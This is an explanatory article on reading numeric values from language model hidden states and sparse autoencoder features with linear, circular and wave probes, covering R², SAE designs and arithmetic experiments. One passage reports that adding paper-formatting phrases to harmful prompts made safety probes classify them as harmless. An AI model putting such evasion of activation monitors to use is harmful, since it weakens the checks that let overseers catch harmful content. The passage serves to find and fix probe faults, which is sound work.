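# Reading numbers from language models: linear probes on sparse autoencoder features and on raw hidden states

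## What do a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder and an R² measure?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it computes many thousands of unlabeled intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe is about the simplest tool for finding out what information they contain. It is a weighted sum of activations that predicts some property of the text, with weights that a researcher fits to examples. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) credit the technique to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio and use it to flag violent or harassing passages. Probes usually predict a yes or no, as in this case, but they can also predict a quantity, such as the result of an addition.

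A probe can read either raw activations or the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of coordinates, nearly all of them zero at any moment. SAEs are attractive because people can often say what a single coordinate stands for. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a large set of such coordinates from a very small language model, and SAEs for much larger models followed. Few experiments have compared SAE coordinates with raw activations for reading numbers. Most of the evidence concerns yes/no properties and may not carry over to numbers.

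### From a prompt to a vector

Gemma 2 2B is a small open model from Google. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units called tokens, splits numbers into digits, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). So the prompt "327+471=" becomes eight tokens: 3, 2, 7, +, 4, 7, 1 and =. The model looks up a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token and passes the eight vectors through 26 layers.

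A layer adds to these vectors and does not replace them. Leaving aside some rescaling, each layer performs two updates at every token position:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each position separately. The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream. This way of describing transformers goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The value of $x$ at one layer and one token position is a hidden state, or raw activation, written $h$ below.

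The choice of position matters because information flows only forwards through the text. A hidden state at the plus sign can depend on 327 but not on 471. At the equals sign, both operands (the numbers that go into the calculation) are available. The model produces its answer, 798, one digit at a time, so at this position it has to predict only the token "7". That token therefore doesn't show whether the 2,304 numbers in the hidden state at the equals sign already encode the whole value 798.

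### The probe and its penalty

To fit a probe, a researcher runs many additions through the model, saves the hidden state at each equals sign, and pairs it with the correct sum. The language model itself stays fixed. The only things to fit are a weight for each coordinate and one constant:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

The prediction depends only on how far the hidden state lies along the direction of $w$. If the model stores a number along a curve, such as a circle, a linear probe could predict it poorly even though the hidden state fully encodes it.

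Ordinary least squares would choose the $w$ and $b$ with the smallest total squared error. With 500 additions and Gemma's 2,304 coordinates, there are 500 equations and 2,305 unknowns, so infinitely many probes fit every example exactly (barring coincidences among the hidden states). An exact fit would be possible even if the 500 sums were shuffled at random, so a perfect fit on these examples is not evidence that the hidden states encode the sums.

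Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

If the data are centred, so that the constant drops out, and the hidden states form the rows of a matrix $H$, the solution is

$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y$$

With fewer examples than coordinates, $H^\top H$ has no inverse, so least squares has infinitely many solutions. The penalty adds $\lambda I$ with a positive $\lambda$, which makes the matrix invertible and the solution unique. The resulting probe fits the examples somewhat less closely but has smaller weights. For SAE features, the common alternative is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero.

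Neither penalty guarantees that the probe has found a real pattern. To check, the researcher needs held-out data, which are examples not used in the fitting. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, built a set of addition questions with numbers from two to ten digits long, with 1,000 entries for each length, and split it 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. They fitted ridge probes with $\lambda = 0.1$ to the base-2 logarithm of each number, because a regression on the plain values can fail over such a wide range. On this log scale, a 1% error counts about the same for a three-digit number as for a nine-digit one.

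### R², with numbers

The usual score for such a probe is R², which compares its squared error with that of a very dull competitor, one that gives the mean every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

R² measures how much of the spread in the sums a probe accounts for. Suppose the held-out sums are 798, 402, 615 and 185. Their mean is 500, and the squared distances from it add up to 210,858. A probe that predicts 770, 430, 600 and 200 has errors of 28, 28, 15 and 15, whose squares add up to 2,018. Its R² is 1 − 2,018/210,858, or about 0.99, even though none of the four predictions is correct. Errors of the same size give a higher R² when the sums are more spread out.

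The score can also fall below zero, because R² as used here is not the square of a correlation. On its training data, an unpenalised least-squares probe cannot do worse than the mean, since it could always match the mean by setting every weight to zero and the constant to the mean. On new data it can do worse. A badly overfitted probe that predicts 300, 900, 100 and 700 for the four sums above has a total squared error of 1,026,458 and an R² of about −3.9. Even a probe that has learned nothing useful usually scores slightly below zero. If it always predicts 520, the mean of its training set, its error is slightly larger than that of the test set's mean, and its R² is −0.008. A small negative value therefore means that the probe is no better than the mean, while a large one means that it has fitted accidents of its training examples or that the test examples differ from them systematically.

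### What the sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state into a list of features $f$, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate hidden state:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature $f_j$ is zero or positive and has its own direction in activation space, column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The SAE reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is a constant vector plus the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The SAE error is the difference $h - \hat{h}$.

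Training minimises a loss with two terms that pull against each other:

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, S(f)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and $S$ penalises codes with too many active features. Neither term depends on sums, operands or any other label. The training data are hidden states from ordinary text, so discarding all arithmetic information would increase an SAE's loss only to the extent that arithmetic contributes to the squared error on that text.

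SAEs differ mainly in the rule $\sigma$ that sets some coordinates to zero. Suppose five features have the values −1.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0 before the rule applies.

The oldest rule, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0. Four of the five values are still nonzero, so designers make the features sparser by adding an L1 penalty, which here is the sum of the feature values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) explains that this penalty pushes every positive value towards zero, including those that should be large.

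TopK, the rule Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, the example becomes 0, 0, 0, 0.9 and 3.0. Because $k$ fixes the number of active features, the loss needs no sparsity term. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active features than others. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes.

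JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold $\theta$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. With all thresholds at 0.5, the example again gives 0.9 and 3.0, but another token might have one active feature or two hundred. Unlike ReLU, JumpReLU can remove small values without shrinking the larger ones. A ReLU encoder could also remove 0.2 and 0.4 by subtracting 0.5 from every value, but 0.9 and 3.0 would then become 0.4 and 2.5. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) proposed JumpReLU for SAEs, with a penalty on the number of active features rather than their size. On Gemma 2 9B, its reconstructions were at least as accurate as those of TopK at the same sparsity, and often slightly better.

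### The size of a real one

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so most people who probe them use SAEs that someone else trained. The most common suite in this literature is Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. For the 2B model's residual stream, they provide SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features at all 26 layers, and with a million features at three layers.

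Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists measurements for one sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reads the residual stream after layer 12 (the thirteenth layer, because numbering starts at zero). The SAE turns a hidden state of 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 80, or one in 200, are active on an average token. Its reconstruction accounts for 0.75 of the variance in the hidden states, which is the same ratio as R² with the hidden state itself as the target. Replacing the real hidden state with the reconstruction as the model runs raises the loss on next-token prediction only slightly, from 2.94 to 3.05. We can't tell from either figure whether the quarter of the variance that the SAE misses includes the 798, because both are averages over general text, in which equals signs are rare.

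The figure of 80 is an average over features that are active at very different rates. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied Gemma Scope features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens and found that they tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This is probably because a feature's activation can't be negative, so a quantity that varies both ways along a direction needs two features.

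Other models have their own SAE suites. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and uses a training method that can target a chosen number of active features. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, with 50 or 100 features active per token out of 32,000 to 128,000. Researchers also still use older SAEs. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) works partly with GPT-2, whose SAEs expand 768 numbers into 32,000 features.

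### Four inputs for one probe

"Probing with an SAE" can mean several things, and papers do not always make plain which. At the equals sign of "327+471=" a linear probe for 798 could take any of these as its input:

| Probe input | Length (Gemma 2 2B, layer 12) | What a high held-out R² would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state $h$ | 2,304 | A weighted sum of raw activations gives the number |
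| All SAE features $f$ | 16,384, about 80 of them nonzero | The sparse code keeps the number in a form that a weighted sum can use |
| A few selected SAE features | Often 16 or 128 | A small set of features is enough for the number |
| SAE reconstruction $\hat{h}$ | 2,304 | The number is still linearly readable after encoding and decoding |

A probe on the hidden state is a raw probe. It involves no SAE, so it sets the standard for the rest.

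A linear probe on all the SAE features might do worse than one on the raw hidden state, because the features leave out some of the information in it. It might also do better, even though the features are computed from the hidden state and cannot add information. The rule that sets features to zero is nonlinear, so if ten features switch on at ten different magnitudes, a weighted sum of them can follow a curve that no weighted sum of the raw coordinates could. A better result for the SAE probe would then mean that the number was easier to read linearly from the features, and a small nonlinear probe on the hidden state might do equally well.

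Tillman and Mossing's SAE keeps 64 of 512,000 features and sets the rest to zero. They note that this destroys some information, so they also probed the values before zeroing. At a single token position, those values are a linear function of the hidden state. Without the zeroing, a linear probe on them is therefore a raw probe with a different penalty.

The number of examples also matters more for the SAE probe. An 80% share of Zhu and colleagues' data would give 7,200 additions for training, about three times the number of raw coordinates (2,304) but less than half the number of SAE features (16,384). Many of those features will never be active on an addition prompt and drop out, but the SAE probe can still overfit much more easily.

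Fitting a probe to only a few features gives it less room to overfit. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) ranks features by how much their average value differs between "yes" and "no" examples in the training set, then fits a probe to the top 16 or 128. A sum doesn't divide examples into two classes, so a study of numbers needs another way to select features, such as each feature's correlation with the sum or an L1 penalty. If a probe on a few selected features has a low R², the number may be missing from the code, or it may be spread over more features than the probe used.

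The reconstruction probe is the one people most often skip, and it is the most useful for finding out where a loss occurred. Since $\hat{h}$ is a linear function of the features, any probe on it with weights $v$ and constant $c$ is also a probe on the features:

$$v \cdot \hat{h} + c = (W_{\text{dec}}^\top v) \cdot f + (v \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + c)$$

A probe $v$ fitted on the reconstruction is a restricted probe on the SAE features, because its 16,384 feature weights all follow from the 2,304 entries of $v$. A stricter test applies the raw probe $w$, with its weights unchanged, to the reconstruction. Because $w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat{h} + w \cdot (h - \hat{h})$, any change in the prediction comes only from the SAE error. Refitting the probe on reconstructions is more lenient, since the new weights can compensate if the SAE has shrunk or shifted the number in a regular way.

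### Why probe the features at all

SAE features can hold no more information than the hidden state, but a probe trained on them is easier to interpret, which is one reason to use them. A raw probe's 2,304 weights apply to coordinates with no particular meaning, whereas an SAE probe gives a list of features, and a person can look up the texts that typically activate each one.

A readable list of features can help find faults in a probe, as Bricken, Marcus and colleagues show in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained yes/no probes to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons and found that one feature with a strong pull towards "harmless" was active on instructions for formatting academic papers. This association was an accident of their synthetic training data. When they added phrases of that kind to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the raw probe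 classified almost all of the altered prompts as harmless. Inspecting the SAE features had thus revealed a fault in the raw probe too, which has no readable list of its own. For an addition, the same inspection might show whether a probe for 798 relies on features for the sum or on features for the leading digits of the operands. The feature descriptions need checking, however. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian places almost perfectly but had been automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

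The other reason to use SAE features is that they might improve accuracy when labelled examples are few. The SAE has already learned its directions from billions of tokens, so the labels would only have to pick out the right ones. If a single feature rose steadily with the sum, a handful of additions would be enough to fit a slope and a constant. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) is among the papers that suggest SAE features could improve performance as well as explanation. Neuronpedia's measurements for the layer 12 SAE give the idea some support on yes/no tasks. A probe on the five best features reaches 88% accuracy, against 78% for the five best coordinates of the hidden state. But probes on all the features and all the coordinates reach 96% and 95%. Five raw coordinates are also a weak baseline, because nothing leads a model to align its concepts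 with single coordinates.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes more strictly, against methods that included probes on the full raw hidden states, with training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. Adding SAE probes to the available methods brought no average improvement across 113 datasets. All 113 had yes/no targets, which the researchers chose because people mostly think of SAE features as either on or off.

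## How accurately can numbers be read from raw hidden states?

Published accuracy figures for probes that read numbers from raw hidden states vary widely. On Mistral 7B, a small open model, one team's probes read fewer than half of the numbers to within 1% of the true value, while another team's recovered every held-out number exactly. The second team used only numbers up to 2,000, which made the task easier, but much of the difference comes from whether the probe fits the shape in which the model stores numbers.

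### Four ways to store a number

The simplest code is a single direction $u$ for the value $x$:

$$h = h_0 + x\,u$$

If a hidden state encodes a number linearly, going from 17 to 18 moves the state exactly as far as going from 917 to 918, and a linear probe can read the value perfectly.

A model could instead use a direction for the logarithm:

$$h = h_0 + (\log_2 x)\,u$$

In this logarithmic code, doubling a number always moves the hidden state by the same amount, so consecutive small numbers are further apart than consecutive large ones. A linear probe can recover $\log_2 x$ exactly but can only approximate $x$. For numbers spread evenly from 100 to 999, the best straight-line fit to $x$ has an R² of about 0.93, which still leaves a typical error of about 70.

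A third possibility is a circle for each decimal digit, with digit $d$ at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

The number 798 is then represented by three points, one for each digit, on circles in three separate planes. A value probe reads these digits poorly because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but lie at opposite ends of the scale. The best weighted sum of a digit's two coordinates predicts the digit with an R² of only 0.63. R² is also 0.63 for the full numbers from 0 to 999, even though the three points together identify each number exactly.

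The last code also uses circles, but the whole number goes round each of them, at several different speeds:

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100$$

The position on each circle gives the remainder when $x$ is divided by the period $T$. In an example from *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, 17 sits at 1 on the circle for period 2, at 2 for period 5, at 7 for period 10 and at 17 for period 100. The period-10 circle is the same as the circle for the units digit, but the period-100 circle differs from the one for the tens digit because the position on it changes with every step from 10 to 19, while the tens digit stays at 1.

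A circle with a period of 100 is enough to tell all the numbers below 100 apart. Goodfire leaves open why there are also circles with shorter periods, but suggests that long-period circles are imprecise. On the period-100 circle, 16, 17 and 18 are each less than four degrees from the next, while on the period-2 circle 17 is directly opposite the other two. All six circles together also identify each number from 0 to 99 exactly, but a linear value probe on them reaches an R² of at most 0.79.

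A feature manifold is a curve or surface along which a quantity varies in this way. The R² figures above apply to a noiseless hidden state with only one code, but a real model may mix several. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe numbers as lying on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles.

Linear probes can still read a digit or remainder stored on a circle if they are trained to predict its cosine and sine. Both are weighted sums of the hidden state, so two ordinary ridge probes can predict them, and the angle of the point with those two coordinates gives the digit or remainder. A linear classifier also works. It computes ten weighted sums, one per digit, and picks the largest. When ten digits are evenly spaced on a circle, each lies farther in its own direction than the other nine, so ten such sums can identify every digit correctly. In both methods, the only nonlinear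 step comes after the weighted sums.

### A high R² with low precision

Zhu and colleagues fitted their probes to the logarithm of each number. They gave LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B questions of the form "What is the sum of *a* and *b*?" and probed for each operand at its last digit and for the model's answer at the last token of the prompt. R² was high from the first layer onward, but when they converted the predictions back from logarithms, fewer than half at every layer were within 1% of the right number.

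The range of the numbers explains how both can be true. The operands have two to ten digits, so almost all the variance in their logarithms comes from length. A predictor given only the number of digits would have an R² of about 0.99. Even with an R² of 0.999, the typical error would be about 20%. Zhu and colleagues found that predictions from the first layer of LLaMA-2 7B formed horizontal bands, with similar predictions for all numbers of the same length, so that layer seems to provide little more than length. By layer 10, the predictions followed the true values closely.

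A control experiment shows that the probes picked up more than the operands' length. For each question, the researchers drew a random number with as many digits as the operands and fitted a probe to predict it. The number was not in the prompt, so the probe could find only its length. The probe's errors were consistently larger than those for the real operands.

They also fitted small neural networks with 256 hidden units to test whether the code was linear. These did no better than the linear probes, and the researchers concluded that models encode numbers linearly, or nearly so. The comparison does not support so strong a conclusion. The networks had the same target as the probes, the logarithm, and about 7,200 training examples. If the model stores exact digits on circles, a general-purpose network would have to learn the circles from those examples, and it may have failed to.

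They then tried to change the model's answers with the probe. While Mistral 7B worked on four-digit additions, they pushed its hidden states a fixed distance along the direction of the probe's weights:

$$h' = h + 2\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

This made the answer larger in 73% of cases when applied to layers 14 to 19, far more often than pushing along the hidden state's own direction did. So the direction has some influence on the answer. But any larger number counted as a success, so the result doesn't show that the answer can be set to a specific number such as 798.

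Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests a different code. They used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run to see how the output changes. They took hidden states from a run on 9999 + 1234 and put them, one digit position at a time, into a run on 5678 + 1234. Replacing the state at the 6 changed the answer from 6912 to 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, as if only the hundreds digit of 5678 had changed. Yet a probe at that position can read the value of all the digits so far, which was 99 in the first run.

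### Digits decode better than values

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the model added values along a line, noise should produce answers off by one or two. An answer that is wrong by exactly 100 looks more like an error in one digit.

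So they fitted a separate circular probe for each digit $d_i$ of a number:

$$P_i\, h \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d_i}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d_i}{10}\right)$$

The matrix $P_i$ has two rows, so it is a pair of linear probes. The angle of the predicted point gives the digit, and joining the digits gives the number. Each prompt contained only a number from 1 to 2,000. The researchers fitted the probes to 1,800 of these numbers and tested them on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right.

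From layer 3 on, accuracy averaged 91% for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. At the best layer, it was 96% for Llama and 100% for Mistral. Placing all 2,000 numbers around one large circle instead gave an average accuracy under 1%.

Levy and Geva repeated the test in the other bases from 2 to 14. Accuracy was about 70% in base 5 and no higher than 16% in the rest. Probes have more digits to get right in a small base, but this doesn't fully explain the low accuracy. Numbers up to 2,000 have at most four digits in bases 9, 10 and 11, yet accuracy in bases 9 and 11 was between 7% and 12%. The probes also read the words "zero" to "fifty" correctly 69% of the time at the best layer of Llama 3 8B, without any training on numbers written as words.

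The digit circles also have some effect on what the model writes. In prompts such as "375 + 0 =", Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Their adaptation of Zhu and colleagues' method to target a particular number succeeded less than 1% of the time. Even 15% is a low success rate, and Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may hold other copies of the number.

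### Probes made of waves

The idea that models store whole numbers as waves goes back to Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They found that slow waves give the rough size of an answer, while fast ones settle details such as whether it is odd or even. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, turned this into a probe. It gives every candidate number $n$ a score and picks the highest:

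$$\text{score}(n) = s(n) \cdot (W h)$$

The vector $s(n)$ is a fitted mixture of sines and cosines of $n$. Because this formula gives a vector for every $n$, the probe can predict numbers that were missing from its training data, unlike an ordinary classifier, which has a separate set of weights for each number. This matters for input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. The token "42" has only one embedding, so holding it out for testing removes 42 from the training data.

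Kadlčík and colleagues tested the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. They compared the wave probe with probes for the value, the logarithm and the binary digits. On numbers not seen in training, the wave probe was the best of the four and close to perfect on nearly every model. Its accuracy was zero on shuffled embeddings, so its success depended on order already present in the original embeddings.

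*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2026) moved on from embeddings, the model's starting point, to the hidden states for numbers in ordinary sentences about medicine, cooking, dates and arithmetic. Its version of the probe also fits the frequency, height and offset of each wave. On six models, the probe nearly always identified more than 80% of unseen numbers exactly, and usually more than 90%. Most of the weaker results came from the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted to ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes fitted to arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences.

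Different model families seem to encode numbers in much the same way. Štefánik and colleagues compared the embeddings of eight models and found that the pattern of similarities between numbers was more consistent across models than the pattern for random tokens. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. The exact figure means little, because they chose 63 as the highest count with perfect agreement, but random tokens showed no comparable agreement. One probe still does not fit every model, because the directions and the length of the hidden states differ.

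In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted linear classifiers to number embeddings from models ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). The classifiers predicted the remainder after division by various numbers, and were scored on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For division by 10, which gives the last digit, every model scored above 99. For division by 7, DeepSeek-V3 scored 84 and all the others scored close to chance or below it. The last digit is therefore easy to read across this range of model sizes, but other remainders may be readable only in some models.

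They also found that a linear classifier can fail to read numbers from embeddings that have a clear periodic pattern. They trained a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger period-10 pattern, yet a linear classifier trained on them to predict the last digit did no better than chance. For the classifier to work, the embeddings of 7, 17 and 27 have to lie close together compared with their distance from those of 8, 18 and 28. In the LSTM, the differences within each group were much larger than the differences between groups.

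Long numbers are also harder to read because Llama 3's tokenizer splits them into pieces of up to three digits. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the earlier pieces can be read from the hidden state at the last one. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, they could read the piece just before the last one 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly beyond three pieces and was close to zero for the fifth piece back.

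### Numbers that the model has to compute

Except for Zhu and colleagues' probes for the model's answer, all these results concern numbers already in the prompt. For a probe to read 327 from a hidden state, the model only has to preserve the number from the prompt. The sum of 327 and 471 is not in the prompt, so a hidden state can contain it only if the model has computed it.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied this with the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They gave it three-digit additions with sums below 1,000 and probed the hidden state at the equals sign for the hundreds digit of the sum. The model got about 1% of such additions wrong, nearly always in that digit. To study the errors, they built a set of 800 problems with about as many wrong answers as right ones, and used 560 of them for training.

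They compared four probes:

- a ridge regression that predicts the digit and rounds to the nearest whole number
- a circular probe, which reads the digit from an angle
- a logistic classifier with ten weighted sums
- a neural network with 512 hidden units

The last three improved from layer to layer and levelled off at around 92% in the final layers. The ridge regression did poorly throughout. It had only 560 examples for 2,304 coordinates and a light penalty, so overfitting may have contributed. But the logistic classifier succeeded with the same examples and far more weights. It is also as linear as the ridge regression until its final step, when it picks the class with the largest sum.

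The 92% accuracy is for probes trained to read the model's own answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan also trained probes to read the correct answer, and their accuracy also exceeded 90%. Since the two answers differed in about half the problems, a probe that could read only the model's answer would have given the correct one only about half the time. The hidden state therefore contains information about the correct digit even when the model is about to write a wrong one. Checking whether the two probes agree is a good way to detect errors, and most detectors of this general kind were more than 90% accurate.

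A probe might also get the correct answer by adding the operands itself after reading them from the hidden state. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan checked this at layer 5, where neural network probes could read each operand digit with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the sum failed there, so having the operands available was evidently not enough for a probe to compute it. The researchers still don't claim that the model stores a clean copy of the correct answer. They think it more likely that the probes sharpen partial, noisy information about it.

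For Gemma, the hundreds digit is the next token, so by the last layers the hidden state has to contain the model's prediction of that digit. The experiment does not show whether it also contains the rest of the sum.

Llama 3.1 8B gives a clearer view, because it writes any number up to 999 as a single token and so needs the whole sum at once. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the paper behind Goodfire's article, gave it additions of two numbers from 1 to 100. For each period $T$ from 1 to 150, they fitted two linear probes to the hidden state at the last token:

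$$w_{\sin} \cdot h + b_{\sin} \approx \sin\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}, \qquad w_{\cos} \cdot h + b_{\cos} \approx \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T}$$

The waves that could be reliably recovered had periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They encode the sum rather than either operand, and they emerge in the middle layers.

Llama uses the same code for questions that are not obviously about numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues used the probes they had fitted on plain addition to overwrite the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours, and the model's answers changed to match. They had to make the waves ten times their natural size for this to work, which suggests that other parts of the hidden state also carry the answer. When they copied the sum from a month question into an addition prompt, the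 model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, because the waves, whose periods go up to 100, are the same for both numbers.

Štefánik and colleagues found that when the model answered an addition problem correctly, a wave probe on at least one layer read the correct result in 98.6% of cases. For multiplication, the figure was 74%. These figures count success at any layer, so a probe at one fixed layer would do less well.

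| Number to be read | Source and model | Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand in the prompt, 2 to 10 digits | Zhu and colleagues, LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B | Linear, for the logarithm | Under 50% within 1% |
| Number in the prompt, up to 2,000 | Levy and Geva, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | A circle for each digit | 91–92% exact on average, 96–100% at the best layer |
| Number in an ordinary sentence, up to 999 | Štefánik and colleagues, six models | Waves | Mostly over 90% exact |
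| Computed: the model's own answer | Zhu and colleagues, LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B | Linear, for the logarithm | Under 50% within 1% |
| Computed: hundreds digit of the sum | Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, Gemma 2 2B | Circular, logistic or neural network | About 92% for the model's answer, over 90% for the correct one |
| Computed: whole sum, when the model is right | Štefánik and colleagues | Waves | 98.6% exact at one layer or another |

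The rows show that exact readings are possible for both given and computed numbers. They differ in model, range and scoring, so they can't be used to measure how much harder computed numbers are to read.

### When the probe has the wrong shape

A low score is therefore weak evidence that a number is missing from the hidden state. In perhaps the starkest case, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan tested probes on worked solutions in free-form text. At its best layer, ridge regression got the first digit of the model's next result right 3% of the time, while the logistic classifier got it right 87% of the time. Štefánik and colleagues report a similar gap for long numbers. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates hidden states into predicted tokens, recovered earlier pieces of a number at most half the time and none from more than two tokens back, although the wave probe could read the nearest piece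 almost perfectly.

Wave probes can also have the wrong shape. Kadlčík and colleagues' probe did badly on only one model in their study, OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings show little of the usual wave pattern. Yet that model got only 0.05% of its additions wrong, a lower error rate than any of the smaller models in its family, so it must represent the numbers in some form that the probe doesn't match.

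A raw probe for the plain value is therefore a poor baseline for comparison with SAE features, which may follow a circle where raw coordinates cannot. A fairer test would also fit raw probes to the sines and cosines, which requires only ridge regression.

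## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a number?

A sparse autoencoder can make a number easier, slightly harder, or impossible for a linear probe to read. The outcome depends on the shape of the model's code for the number and on how much that code contributes to the variance of the hidden states.

Given enough examples to rule out overfitting, an SAE probe on all the features does at least as well as a reconstruction probe, because every reconstruction probe is also a probe on the features. No other comparison between the probes has a guaranteed result. The SAE probe can do better than the raw probe because it can gain from the encoder's nonlinear step, or worse because it can't use anything that is present only in the SAE error.

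### Three cases

Take a quantity $v$ that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives it a variance of 1/12. There is no noise, and every probe is a least-squares fit to unlimited examples. R² then depends on how the model stores $v$ and what the SAE does with it:

| Code for $v$ | Raw probe | SAE probe | Reconstruction probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An angle on a circle; ten SAE features each cover a tenth of it | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
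| One direction; one SAE feature, which is zero below 0.3 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A weak direction that the SAE drops | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the circle, the hidden state is the point $(\cos 2\pi v, \sin 2\pi v)$. The cosine is no help to a linear probe, because it is the same for $v$ and $1-v$. The sine has a variance of 1/2, and its covariance with $v$ is $\int_0^1 v \sin 2\pi v\, dv = -1/(2\pi)$. The best fit therefore has

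$$R^2 = \frac{\left(1/2\pi\right)^2}{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{12}} = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61$$

Now suppose that each of the ten SAE features equals 1 on its own tenth of the circle and 0 elsewhere. A real encoder can come close to this. The dot product of the hidden state with the direction of an arc's midpoint is above 0.951, the cosine of 18°, only within that arc. A JumpReLU feature with this threshold is therefore between 0.951 and 1 inside the arc and zero outside it. The SAE probe can give the ten features the weights 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, which are the midpoints of their ranges. The only remaining error is the variation within each tenth:

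$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.1^2/12}{1/12} = 0.99$$

With $n$ features, R² is $1 - 1/n^2$, so even five would reach 0.96.

The reconstruction probe hardly benefits. The decoder turns the ten features into ten points on the original circle. Each point again has only two coordinates, and the best weighted sum of them has an R² of 0.63. The SAE probe does so much better because it has a separate weight for each arc.

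If the model stores $v$ along a single direction, the raw probe is perfect, and an SAE can only do damage. Let the feature $f$ be zero when $v$ is below 0.3 and equal to $v$ otherwise. Its mean is 0.455, its variance 0.1173 and its covariance with $v$ 0.0968:

$$R^2 = \frac{0.0968^2}{0.1173 \times 0.0833} \approx 0.96$$

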